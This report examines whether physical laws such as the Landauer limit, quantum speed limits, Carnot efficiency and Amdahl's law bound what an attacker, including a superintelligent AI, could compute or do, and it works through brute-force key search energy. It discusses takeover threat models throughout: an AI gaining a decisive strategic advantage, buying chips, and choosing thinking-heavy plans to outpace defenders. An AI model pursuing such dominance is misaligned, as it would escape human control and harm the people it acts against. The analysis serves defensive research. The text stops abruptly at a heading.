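# Physical limits on what any attacker can do, however intelligent

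## How can physics limit an attacker of any intelligence?

A physical limit is a bound that a law of nature sets on what anyone can do. For example, no signal travels faster than light, and no engine puts out more energy than it takes in. These limits would apply even to a machine more intelligent than any human, so they come up in debates about how much harm a very capable adversary could do. They particularly interest people who study the risks of advanced AI, because the opponent these researchers worry about most is one whose intelligence nobody can measure in advance. If a law of nature rules out an attack, a defender can stop preparing for it, however intelligent the attacker might be.

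An attacker here is any person, group, state or machine that tries to harm others or take control from them. The literature debates the case of a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds large groups of human experts at almost every task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, makes this definition more concrete. It describes a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on one problem, and that finishes perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot build a superintelligence first and use it to solve the problem.

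The worst outcome in these debates is that such a system gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Gaining that lead is a far bigger undertaking than stealing a database and probably requires moving more matter and using more energy, so a physical limit that doesn't affect the theft may still affect an attempt to dominate.

### Four kinds of barrier

People who say that an attacker "cannot" do something may have any of four quite different barriers in mind.

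Physical limits are the firmest of the four barriers, and the only ones as certain as empirical knowledge gets. An example is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that however intelligent a machine is, its energy has to come from the sun, the Earth or the Moon, and its heat engines cannot exceed the efficiency limit that the nineteenth-century engineer Sadi Carnot worked out. The essay allows that a superintelligence may understand physics better than people do, but holds that it very likely won't overturn the known laws. That seems right, since any new theory would have to reproduce the results of all the experiments that confirmed the old one. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have proposed building safeguards on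 physical limits.

The second kind consists of mathematical conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The best known is P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" that quickly. The conjecture is that some problems in NP cannot be solved that quickly, and modern encryption depends on something similar being true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for settling the question, still lists it as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review's December 2026 article *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

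A barrier of this second kind fell in October 2026. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm for it needs time that grows like 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of later results assumed this Exponential Time Hypothesis. Then OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation, an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of order n·log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

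The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changed less than the headlines suggested. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points to an older, weaker conjecture from 1990 that remains plausible and preserves many of the dependent results with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method does not help with the travelling salesman problem or with NP problems in general. The new algorithms also beat the best older ones only on inputs with far more conditions or variables than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), Majdoddin improved Anthropic's algorithm and computed that it overtakes the older ones at about 2^420 conditions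 in a favourable special case. For general 3-SAT, he estimates the crossover at 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The refutation has therefore not made any computer more useful to an attacker.

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that some of the algorithms now emerging will break encryption systems already in use. He also writes that he is "virtually certain", from several sources, that AI laboratories hold unpublished results in this area, though he had seen no details and would not vouch for what the results are. This is only second-hand evidence. Conjectured barriers can also be proved. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released, on the same day, proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Experts had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine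 in my kitchen*.

The third kind is engineering limits, which present technology sets and better design can move. Genewein and colleagues give the example of large computing clusters, where moving data between memory and processors, or between thousands of chips, can take longer than the calculation. A new kind of interconnect would shift that limit, and a superintelligence is by definition good at design.

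The last limits are human and institutional frictions, such as permits, budgets, suspicious suppliers, laws and unresponsive officials. Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown of AI among their possible bottlenecks, but add that economic pressure and rivalry between nations may override it. Frictions can be very effective against ordinary criminals, but they are also the barriers an attacker can most easily pay or talk its way past. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post about how fast an AI could improve itself, argues that an AI would be more likely to make money and buy chips than to seize a chip factory and start producing custom hardware.

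### Google DeepMind's list of limits

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list six fundamental limitations. The table below gives their list, with a right-hand column added for this report that sorts the entries by the kinds of barrier above.

| Limitation | What it covers | Kind of barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; the Landauer limit; ceilings on the speed of computation and on the information that a finite space can hold | Physical limit |
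| Real time | Experiments on systems too complex to simulate precisely, such as weather, organisms or economies, run at the world's own pace | Physical limit, as long as no simulation is good enough |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are out of reach with finite space and energy; building anything takes time, energy and material | Physical limit underneath, engineering limit at today's speeds |
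| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement cap how well anyone can predict or steer events | Mixed: better instruments help up to a point |
| Complexity theory | P versus NP and related questions about how much computing a problem needs | Mostly unproved conjecture |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem | Proved theorem |

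The entry on logic fits none of the four kinds. Its theorems are as certain as anything in physics, but they restrict an attacker very little. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. As *What are the limits of superintelligence?* observes, a program that may answer "don't know" can still settle a great many cases. Someone looking for a flaw in one piece of software needs an answer only for that software.

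Complexity theory has a similar gap, which Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. Its bounds often concern the worst case, while approximate solutions do well in practice. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would show only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, and the attacker's input might not be one of them. In an example from Eurasia Review, in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01 percent of the best possible. Proving that it was the best took until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. Anyone who only needed a short trip, including an attacker, could have used Helsgaun's in March 2003 without the proof.

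Genewein and colleagues warn that the limitations they list do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could achieve any particular thing, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. As far as anyone knows, none of these would violate the speed of light or the Landauer limit, but that does not establish whether they can be done. A commenter raised the same objection to *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, which argued that physical and computational limits would slow an AI's self-improvement. The commenter said the post had shown fairly convincingly that limits exist but had not ruled out a take-off lasting one second, however unlikely that was. To show that a limit would stop an attack, one must also know how much the attack requires and how far away the limit is.

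### Headroom

Headroom is the factor between what people do today and what the physical limit allows. An airliner flies at about 250 metres per second and light travels at 300 million, so aircraft have a headroom of roughly 1.2 million. Even bombers a thousand times faster than today's would be far below the speed of light, so that limit doesn't protect a city from an air raid, and its defenders have to rely on radar and shelters.

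A heat engine that takes in heat at 1,600 °C and gives it off at 27 °C can turn at most 84 percent of that heat into work, by Carnot's formula. The best gas-fired power stations already manage somewhat over 60 percent, so their efficiency can rise by a factor of about 1.3 at most. A plan that depends on getting twice as much electricity from the same gas will fail, however intelligent the planner is.

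A limit with a large headroom usually protects nobody, because most attacks need only what current technology offers or a little more. But even a very distant limit may protect against attacks that need astronomical resources. The usual candidate is trying every possible key of a modern cipher. We also can't infer from the headroom how quickly anyone will use it up. Engineers may take centuries to cover a factor of a million, or may never manage it.

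### Thinking time and physical steps

For many attacks the limits on matter and energy show up as time. Any plan has a part that consists of thinking, such as reading, designing, writing code and deciding whom to deceive. It also has physical steps, whose length depends on matter, energy or distance: shipping a machine, growing a culture of bacteria, waiting for a reaction to finish. A faster mind shortens the thinking. A formula that bears the name of the computer engineer Gene Amdahl gives the effect on the whole:

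S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the plan's original duration spent on thinking, s is the factor by which thinking speeds up, and S is the factor by which the whole plan speeds up. Amdahl's 1967 argument concerned computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck (2026)*, a paper on how much human effort remains when AI agents do the routine work, gives the formula with the number of processors in place of s. The formula is not specific to computers. *Statistical considerations on limitations of supercomputers (2017)* calls it a misconception that the law is valid only for software, and interprets it as a statement about the time an activity takes.

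Suppose a plan takes a human team 100 days, 80 of them thinking and 20 of them physical steps, so that p is 0.8.

| Speed-up of thinking (s) | Thinking | Physical steps | Whole plan | Speed-up of the plan (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 days | 20 days | 100 days | 1 |
| 10 | 8 days | 20 days | 28 days | 3.6 |
| 100 | 19 hours | 20 days | 20.8 days | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 20 days | 20.1 days | 4.98 |
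| 1,000,000 | 7 seconds | 20 days | 20 days | 5.0 |

An attacker who thinks 1,000 times faster still needs about 20 days, and thinking a million times faster saves less than two more hours. As the thinking speedup s grows, the overall speedup S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 5 in this case, but never exceeds it. On this arithmetic, a defender who can notice the attack and respond within 20 days has a chance, however intelligent the attacker is.

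The arithmetic makes two assumptions that a capable attacker would try to get around. The first is that the steps happen in sequence. The total shrinks if the attacker can order two components at once or do its thinking while a parcel is in the post. The second is that each physical step takes a fixed time, which is roughly true of some steps. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence (2026)* argues that experiments delay even very capable reasoners because the work requires fabrication, measurement and often long observation, and that nobody can accelerate experiments "arbitrarily". That leaves room for some acceleration. Better thinking may cut five rounds of testing to two without making any single round faster.

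The formula also doesn't account for the attacker's choice of plan. Suppose the attacker has a second plan that needs 300 days of thinking and only 2 days of physical steps. A human team would reject it because it takes 302 days, against 100 for the first plan. For an attacker that thinks 1,000 times faster, the second plan takes 2.3 days and the first takes 20.1. The two plans take equally long at about twelve times the human team's thinking speed, and above that the second is faster. So p depends on the plan, and an attacker that thinks much faster than humans will look for plans in which p is close to 1. For example, thinking makes up a larger share of stealing a password than of building a missile.

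Faster thinking can let an attacker prepare more attacks, as well as finish one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites a counterpoint to Amdahl by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who proposed holding the time fixed and asking how much more work gets done in it. During the first plan's 20 days of physical steps, the attacker that thinks 1,000 times faster can do 20,000 days' worth of thinking, enough to prepare 250 more plans of the same kind. Each would still need its own materials and 20 days of physical steps, but a defender who had prepared for one attack might face several.

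The essay on forecasting superintelligence uses chess to suggest that the supply of good plans is limited. AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind unveiled in 2017, plays far better than any human, but it wins mostly by doing what good human players do, only more consistently. The essay puts its strength at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, compared with about 2,500 for a grandmaster, and concludes that a grandmaster should reliably beat AlphaZero if the program starts without its queen. This conclusion comes from a calculation, not a match. The essay counts a pawn as 200 points and a queen as ten pawns, and assumes that the points simply add up. That is a strong assumption, because the Elo scale is built on games between players who start with equal material. Still, the essay is right that superior thinking does not make up for every shortage of material.

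One reply questions the essay's choice of game. At noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a competent one. Chess leaves more room for skill, and Go leaves more still, so extrapolating from all three in order of strategic complexity is less reassuring than looking at chess alone. An attack on a real society has more possible moves than Go and no fixed rules. To show that an attacker needs 20 days of physical steps, a defender would have to show that every possible plan needs them, not just one.

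## How much computing does physics allow, and how close is today's hardware?

An AI system thinks by running calculations on chips, which use electricity, give off heat and take time for every step. Physics therefore limits even the thinking part of a plan, which a faster mind can shorten. If today's hardware ran close to these limits, they would cap how much thinking any attacker could do.

### The least energy for erasing a bit

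The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the best-known of these limits at IBM in 1961. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics in a few steps.

Take a memory cell that holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and reset it to 0 whatever it held before. Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. Its formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The reset therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. The second law forbids the total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q, so

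Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin) this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The limit applies only to operations that destroy information. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that the laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If no other part of the computer keeps it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must produce. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the information about which pair it was is lost.

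Antoine Bérut, Sergio Ciliberto and colleagues first tested the limit directly in 2012, using a silica bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water. They used a laser to give the bead two adjacent resting places, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the two places, pushed the bead towards one of them and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's recorded path to calculate how much heat it had given to the water. Quick erasures released well over the limit. When the researchers stretched each erasure over tens of seconds, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

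Engineers have since come fairly close with electronic devices. In *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, Amir (2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy. It works at −269 °C (about 4 kelvin), and the energy needed for cooling considerably reduces its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

Cooling a computer doesn't lower the total energy needed to reach the Landauer limit if the heat has to end up at room temperature. The minimum energy to erase a bit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300 kelvin. But even a perfect refrigerator, by Carnot's formula, needs 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to 300. The total is therefore the same as for erasing the bit at 300 kelvin, and real refrigerators need several times more work than a perfect one.

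### The most operations per second

Landauer's limit concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat. Another limit concerns the energy that a computer contains, whether or not it wastes any. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest level needs at least a time h/4E to reach a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the starting state. Planck's constant, h, is 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so one joule allows at most about 6 × 10³³ such changes per second.

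The proof is short enough to give here, in the version that *Spacetime foam* (2008) contains. A quantum state combines energy levels E₀ = 0, E₁, E₂ and so on, with weights pₙ that add up to 1. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ), where ħ is h/2π. The two states are fully distinguishable when S(t) = 0. For every x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting Eₙt/ħ for x and averaging over the levels gives

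Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero. The inequality then becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t ≥ h/(4E).

Lloyd applied this to the "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that uses all its mass as energy. Since mc² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, the laptop can do at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, however the energy is divided between processors. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could do about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

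The mathematician Hans Bremermann reached a similar figure in the 1960s by a different argument. Bremermann's limit is c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's number. Lloyd notes that critics say its derivation misreads the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, describes Bremermann's treatment as largely disputed. The number is still useful as a rough guide because the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a similar limit.

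The theorem is an incomplete limit on computing because it restricts how often a system can move to a fully distinguishable state, and a computer need not do that at every step. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer whose state is spread over many stages of the same calculation at once, so each step changes the whole state only slightly. With idle steps added before and after the real ones, the machine passes through about three distinguishable states in total, however many operations it performs. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not cap the speed of computing, and that a cap also requires limits on information density and signal speed.

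The Bekenstein bound limits the information in a sphere of radius R containing energy E to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For one kilogram in one litre, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for a hypothetical laptop of that mass and volume is far lower, at 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he counts the states of hot radiation in that volume. A laptop with a terabyte of storage holds about 10¹³ bits.

These quantum bounds are far too high to limit anyone's computing. Nvidia rates its Rubin accelerator, an AI processor presented in January 2026, at 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on four-bit numbers. Even Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would be about 23 orders of magnitude faster. An attacker who wants more computing will run short of electricity long before reaching these bounds, so the energy per operation matters more.

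### How far today's chips are from the limits

The usual unit for this comparison is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule and the Landauer limit at about 3 × 10¹⁹, roughly three million times higher. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the text a rough note.

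The second figure depends on how many bits a FLOP erases. Forethought assumes 10. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it loses 8, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate results. This mostly counts the net loss between input and output, but an ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains over a hundred gates, most of which lose about one bit each. A chip that reached Forethought's ceiling would have to avoid most of those erasures. For conventional logic, the minimum energy is probably about ten times higher, and the headroom is nearer 300,000.

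*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient chips can become using CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors today. According to the paper, a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably. The paper puts the minimum energy per switch at between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and assumes that a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors.

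They then add the cost of charging the wires between transistors, which already accounts for much of the power in modern chips. That cost depends on the length of the wires, their capacitance and the square of the voltage. Shrinking transistors helps with length, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Ho and colleagues drew values for all these quantities at random from their ranges, many times over, and obtained a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. (They give the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but their ranges are so wide that the slip hardly matters.)

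The ceiling allows an improvement of about 207 times over Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. Forethought's figure of 200 for present technology comes from this estimate. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising.

Chips have improved since Forethought wrote. Rubin draws roughly two kilowatts, so at its rated speed it performs about 2.5 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule. Part of the gain over earlier chips comes from using fewer bits per number, and designers can't continue that for long because a number needs at least one bit. Better transistors improve efficiency more slowly. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's new sub-1-nanometre technology is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre chip IBM showed in 2021, and that IBM expects it could reach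 the market within five years.

Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips. At that pace the industry would use up a factor of 200 in about 21 years and a factor of three million in about 58. An AI that is good at designing chips could shorten both periods. The Landauer limit therefore does little to constrain what an attacker could compute in the next decade or two.

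### Reversible computing

Even the Landauer limit can be avoided. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its initial state without erasing anything. In principle such a machine could use arbitrarily little energy, so Forethought allows that its ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ may not be final.

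Adiabatic circuits already work this way. They move electric charge slowly and return most of the energy to the power supply, whereas in ordinary chips each switch dumps its charge and the energy becomes heat. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic test chips. Many performed as expected, but none was scaled up to a commercially useful size.

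DeBenedictis mainly blames the power supply. A reversible chip takes in about as much power as a normal one but returns most of it, so something has to store and release that energy billions of times a second. Ordinary coils lose too much of it. He proposes superconducting coils of a different type, and calculates that a single layer of them would be enough for a small chip that controls quantum computers. A leading AI accelerator would need hundreds of layers.

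The American start-up Vaire Computing is trying to bring the idea to market. Its resonators, one of which measures 34 micrometres across, are too large for the AI chip proposed in *ZettaLith* (2025). t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) describes a promising new component from Vaire but says that further demonstrators must follow.

Saving energy with reversible computing also takes more chips. Adiabatic circuits trade speed for energy "roughly one for one", according to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing them. Running a circuit at a thousandth of the speed cuts the energy per operation about a thousandfold, but the owner then needs a thousand times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. That might suit an attacker with little electricity and plenty of chips, but perhaps not one who has to buy or build them.

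Limited memory also restricts how much energy reversible computing can save. A reversible computer has to store intermediate results, or checkpoints, until it can undo them. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) studied a computer that has limited room for checkpoints and whose reversible steps each use some energy. They proved that for long calculations the schedule that uses the least energy repeats a block of reversible steps and erases one checkpoint after each block. For example, if there is room for four checkpoints, a reversible step uses 1 unit of energy and an erasure uses 8, the best schedule advances four stages with nine reversible steps and one erasure, using 17 units. Erasing a checkpoint at every stage would use 36, so reversibility roughly halves the energy in this case.

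### How many brains could a data centre run?

Comparing computers with the human brain makes operations per joule easier to picture. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime's learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that this rate is enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. The estimates he found most relevant ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

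The table applies these numbers to a one-gigawatt data centre, the scale that the largest AI sites are now reaching. It assumes that all the power goes into the chips and that they run at their peak rating.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Brain-equivalents at 10¹⁵ per second | Range (10¹⁷ to 10¹³ per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 25 million | 250,000 to 2.5 billion |
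| Ho and colleagues' ceiling for CMOS | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 billion | 47 million to 470 billion |
| Landauer limit, in Forethought's estimate | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 30 trillion | 300 billion to 3 quadrillion |

Cooling takes some of the power and chips run well below their peak, which might make every entry several times lower. The uncertainty about the brain's computing power matters more, because it spans a factor of 10,000. A brain-equivalent here is just an amount of arithmetic, so 25 million of them could match 25 million workers only with software that uses the arithmetic as well as a brain does.

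### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan argue in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* that energy use limits superintelligence, at least on present computer architectures. They reason that a superintelligence would be more intelligent than a human brain but orders of magnitude less energy-efficient. It would also have to outdo a large population, not just one person, which multiplies the energy again. They conclude that it would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than industrial society has available.

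Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence can be used to estimate how much power it would need. Tens of thousands of experts working at ten times human speed would equal perhaps 500,000 brains. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Rubin chips would need about 20 megawatts to match them. If it performs 10¹⁷, they would need two gigawatts, which is a lot of electricity but well within a large company's means.

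The world's electricity supply averages about 3,500 gigawatts, so the conclusion would hold only if a brain did about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That is more than a thousand times the top of the range in the table. The figure might be right if an AI had to copy the chemistry of every neuron, but there is little reason to think it must, just as an aircraft does not have to copy feathers. Carlsmith puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second at less than 10 percent, so the argument is not entirely ruled out.

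The premise about efficiency is also weaker than it once was. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only twice Rubin's rating. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, it would be 200 times as efficient as Rubin. Either way, the gap depends on present engineering, and the Landauer limit leaves plenty of room to close it.

Energy might still cap intelligence in a more general sense, and Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to express that as a theorem. He scores a system's intelligence I by its weighted success on a fixed list of tasks. He then assumes that I is at most α times the number of irreversible bit operations, where α is the intelligence that one such operation yields. Combining this with the Landauer limit, he shows that a system which works for a time τ needs power P such that

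P/I ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (ατ)

where F is the factor by which real hardware exceeds the minimum. The algebra is sound, but the result gives no numerical cap because nobody knows α. The assumption behind it is also open to question. Perrier argues that planning has to merge or overwrite alternatives and is therefore irreversible, whereas Bennett's method shows that a computer with enough memory can undo such steps and erase very little. Perrier himself writes that the generality of the link between intelligence and irreversible operations is unclear. A sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), accounts separately for the hardware that runs a system and the hardware that trains it.

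Still, α reflects the weakness in any argument from energy, which is that better software gets more out of each operation. Forethought guesses that software could make training about 10¹² times more efficient. About five of those twelve orders of magnitude come from comparing a human's lifetime of learning with the 10²⁹ FLOP it expected GPT-6 to use in training. The rest come from hoped-for improvements in data and from algorithms better than the brain's, which it estimates could add four to ten orders. The total adds one guess to another, but even a thousandth of that improvement would help an attacker more than all the gains that Ho and colleagues think possible in CMOS chips.

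### Could machines think thousands of times faster than people?

A data centre could also use its operations to run fewer, faster minds. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, and possibly millions or billions. Its argument is that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about 100 times. If a computer needed 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, it could still do the work of a million successive firings each second, 10,000 times as many as a neuron.

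Energy does not prevent running a brain-equivalent at 10,000 times human speed. This takes 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 400 kilowatts on Rubin chips. A gigawatt would support 2,500 such brain-equivalents, which together would do as much thinking as 25 million minds at human speed.

The calculation leaves out the movement of data. In figures collected by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while fetching one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Present chips spread that energy over many users' requests by using each fetched number for all of them at once. A single mind running alone at top speed could not do this, so it would have to keep most of its memory right beside its processors. Signals would still need time to cross the machine.

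According to the website, scientists don't agree on how many transistors it takes to simulate whether a neuron fires. So the factor of 10,000 is only what switching speed permits, and nobody has shown that a working mind could reach it. But an attacker doesn't need the full speedup. If this overhead cut the factor to 100, the 80 days of thinking in the earlier example would still shrink to 19 hours.

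## Could any attacker try every possible encryption key?

Trying every possible key of a modern cipher takes so many operations that even the distant Landauer limit may matter.

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and the method is usually public. The most widely used cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. Its keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. In a brute-force search, an attacker who has a scrambled message and some idea of what it contains decrypts it with one key after another until the result makes sense. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. On average, the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them.

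Brute-force search is easy to divide among many machines. Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* gives the example of a processor that tests one 64-bit key every 5 nanoseconds. It would need about 3,000 years to test all possible keys, but 65,536 such processors would finish in 16 days. A 128-bit key has 18 billion billion times as many possible values as a 64-bit key.

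### The energy needed to count

The best-known argument that physics rules out trying every key considers only the energy needed to count through the keys, not to test them. In *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier (1996) imagined an ideal computer as cold as the background radiation of the universe, which uses energy kT each time it sets or clears a bit. A year of the Sun's output could power a 187-bit counter through all its values, and a typical supernova could do the same for a 219-bit counter. Schneier concluded that brute-force attacks on 256-bit keys will be infeasible "until computers are built from something other than matter".

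Two of Schneier's constants need correcting. The minimum energy is kT ln 2, and the background temperature is 2.7 kelvin, not the 3.2 he used. With these values, the Sun's output over a year could run a 188-bit counter through every value, and the supernova's energy could do the same for a 221-bit counter. The corrections hardly matter, because doubling the energy adds only one bit to the counter.

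The table gives the energy needed to count through all the keys at room temperature, charging one bit erasure per key.

| Key length | Energy to count through all keys | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 0.05 joules | Lifting an apple about 5 centimetres |
| 128 bits | 10¹⁸ joules | Three days of the world's electricity |
| 192 bits | 2 × 10³⁷ joules | The Sun's output for 1,500 years |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules | The mass-energy of nearly two billion Suns |

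Counting through every 128-bit key at the Landauer limit would take about 0.2 percent of the energy the world uses in a year. The blogger fspreen got a similar result with figures for 2013, finding that a year's energy would be enough for 137 bits. The energy needed for counting therefore puts 256-bit keys out of reach of any attacker subject to the Landauer limit, but it doesn't protect 128-bit keys.

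Testing a key takes much more energy than counting it. One AES decryption takes tens of thousands of logic operations, most of which erase information in an ordinary chip. If each test erased only 10,000 bits, a full search for a 128-bit key would need 10²² joules even with chips working at the Landauer limit. That is about 16 years of the world's energy use, and a one-gigawatt data centre would take about 300,000 years to use that much energy.

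This also undermines a joking example of Schneier's. He imagined a slick of 10²³ algae cells, a metre deep and covering 518 square kilometres of ocean, in which each cell tests a million keys per second. The slick would find a 128-bit key in just over a century. But sunlight on that area averages perhaps 100 gigawatts, enough for only about 360 bit erasures per test. The slick would have to be many times larger, or use logic that erases fewer bits per test.

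Actual hardware is far less efficient than this. Bitcoin miners run the world's largest brute-force search, repeating a scrambling function until its output meets a condition. According to *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*, all the mining machines of 2026 would need about 9 billion years to try every 128-bit key. Goucher (2021), in *Low grade randomness for padding*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, calculated what miners could do with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. With 2021 chips, they could make about 10²⁷ attempts per second and would need about 11,000 years to try every 128-bit key. Goucher assumed that chips had room to become a thousand times more efficient, which would cut the time to 11 years. So 128-bit keys are safe from anyone who doesn't control energy on the scale of a planet, though better hardware could slowly reduce that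 margin.

These figures assume that the key is random. Attackers looking for a password can try the likely ones first. In other cases, an attacker may need to find only one of many keys. If a badly designed system lets the attacker test each guess against a billion keys at once, the search for the first match is a billion times shorter. Valsorda notes that the protocol that secures web traffic has a wide margin against this.

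### Avoiding the Landauer limit

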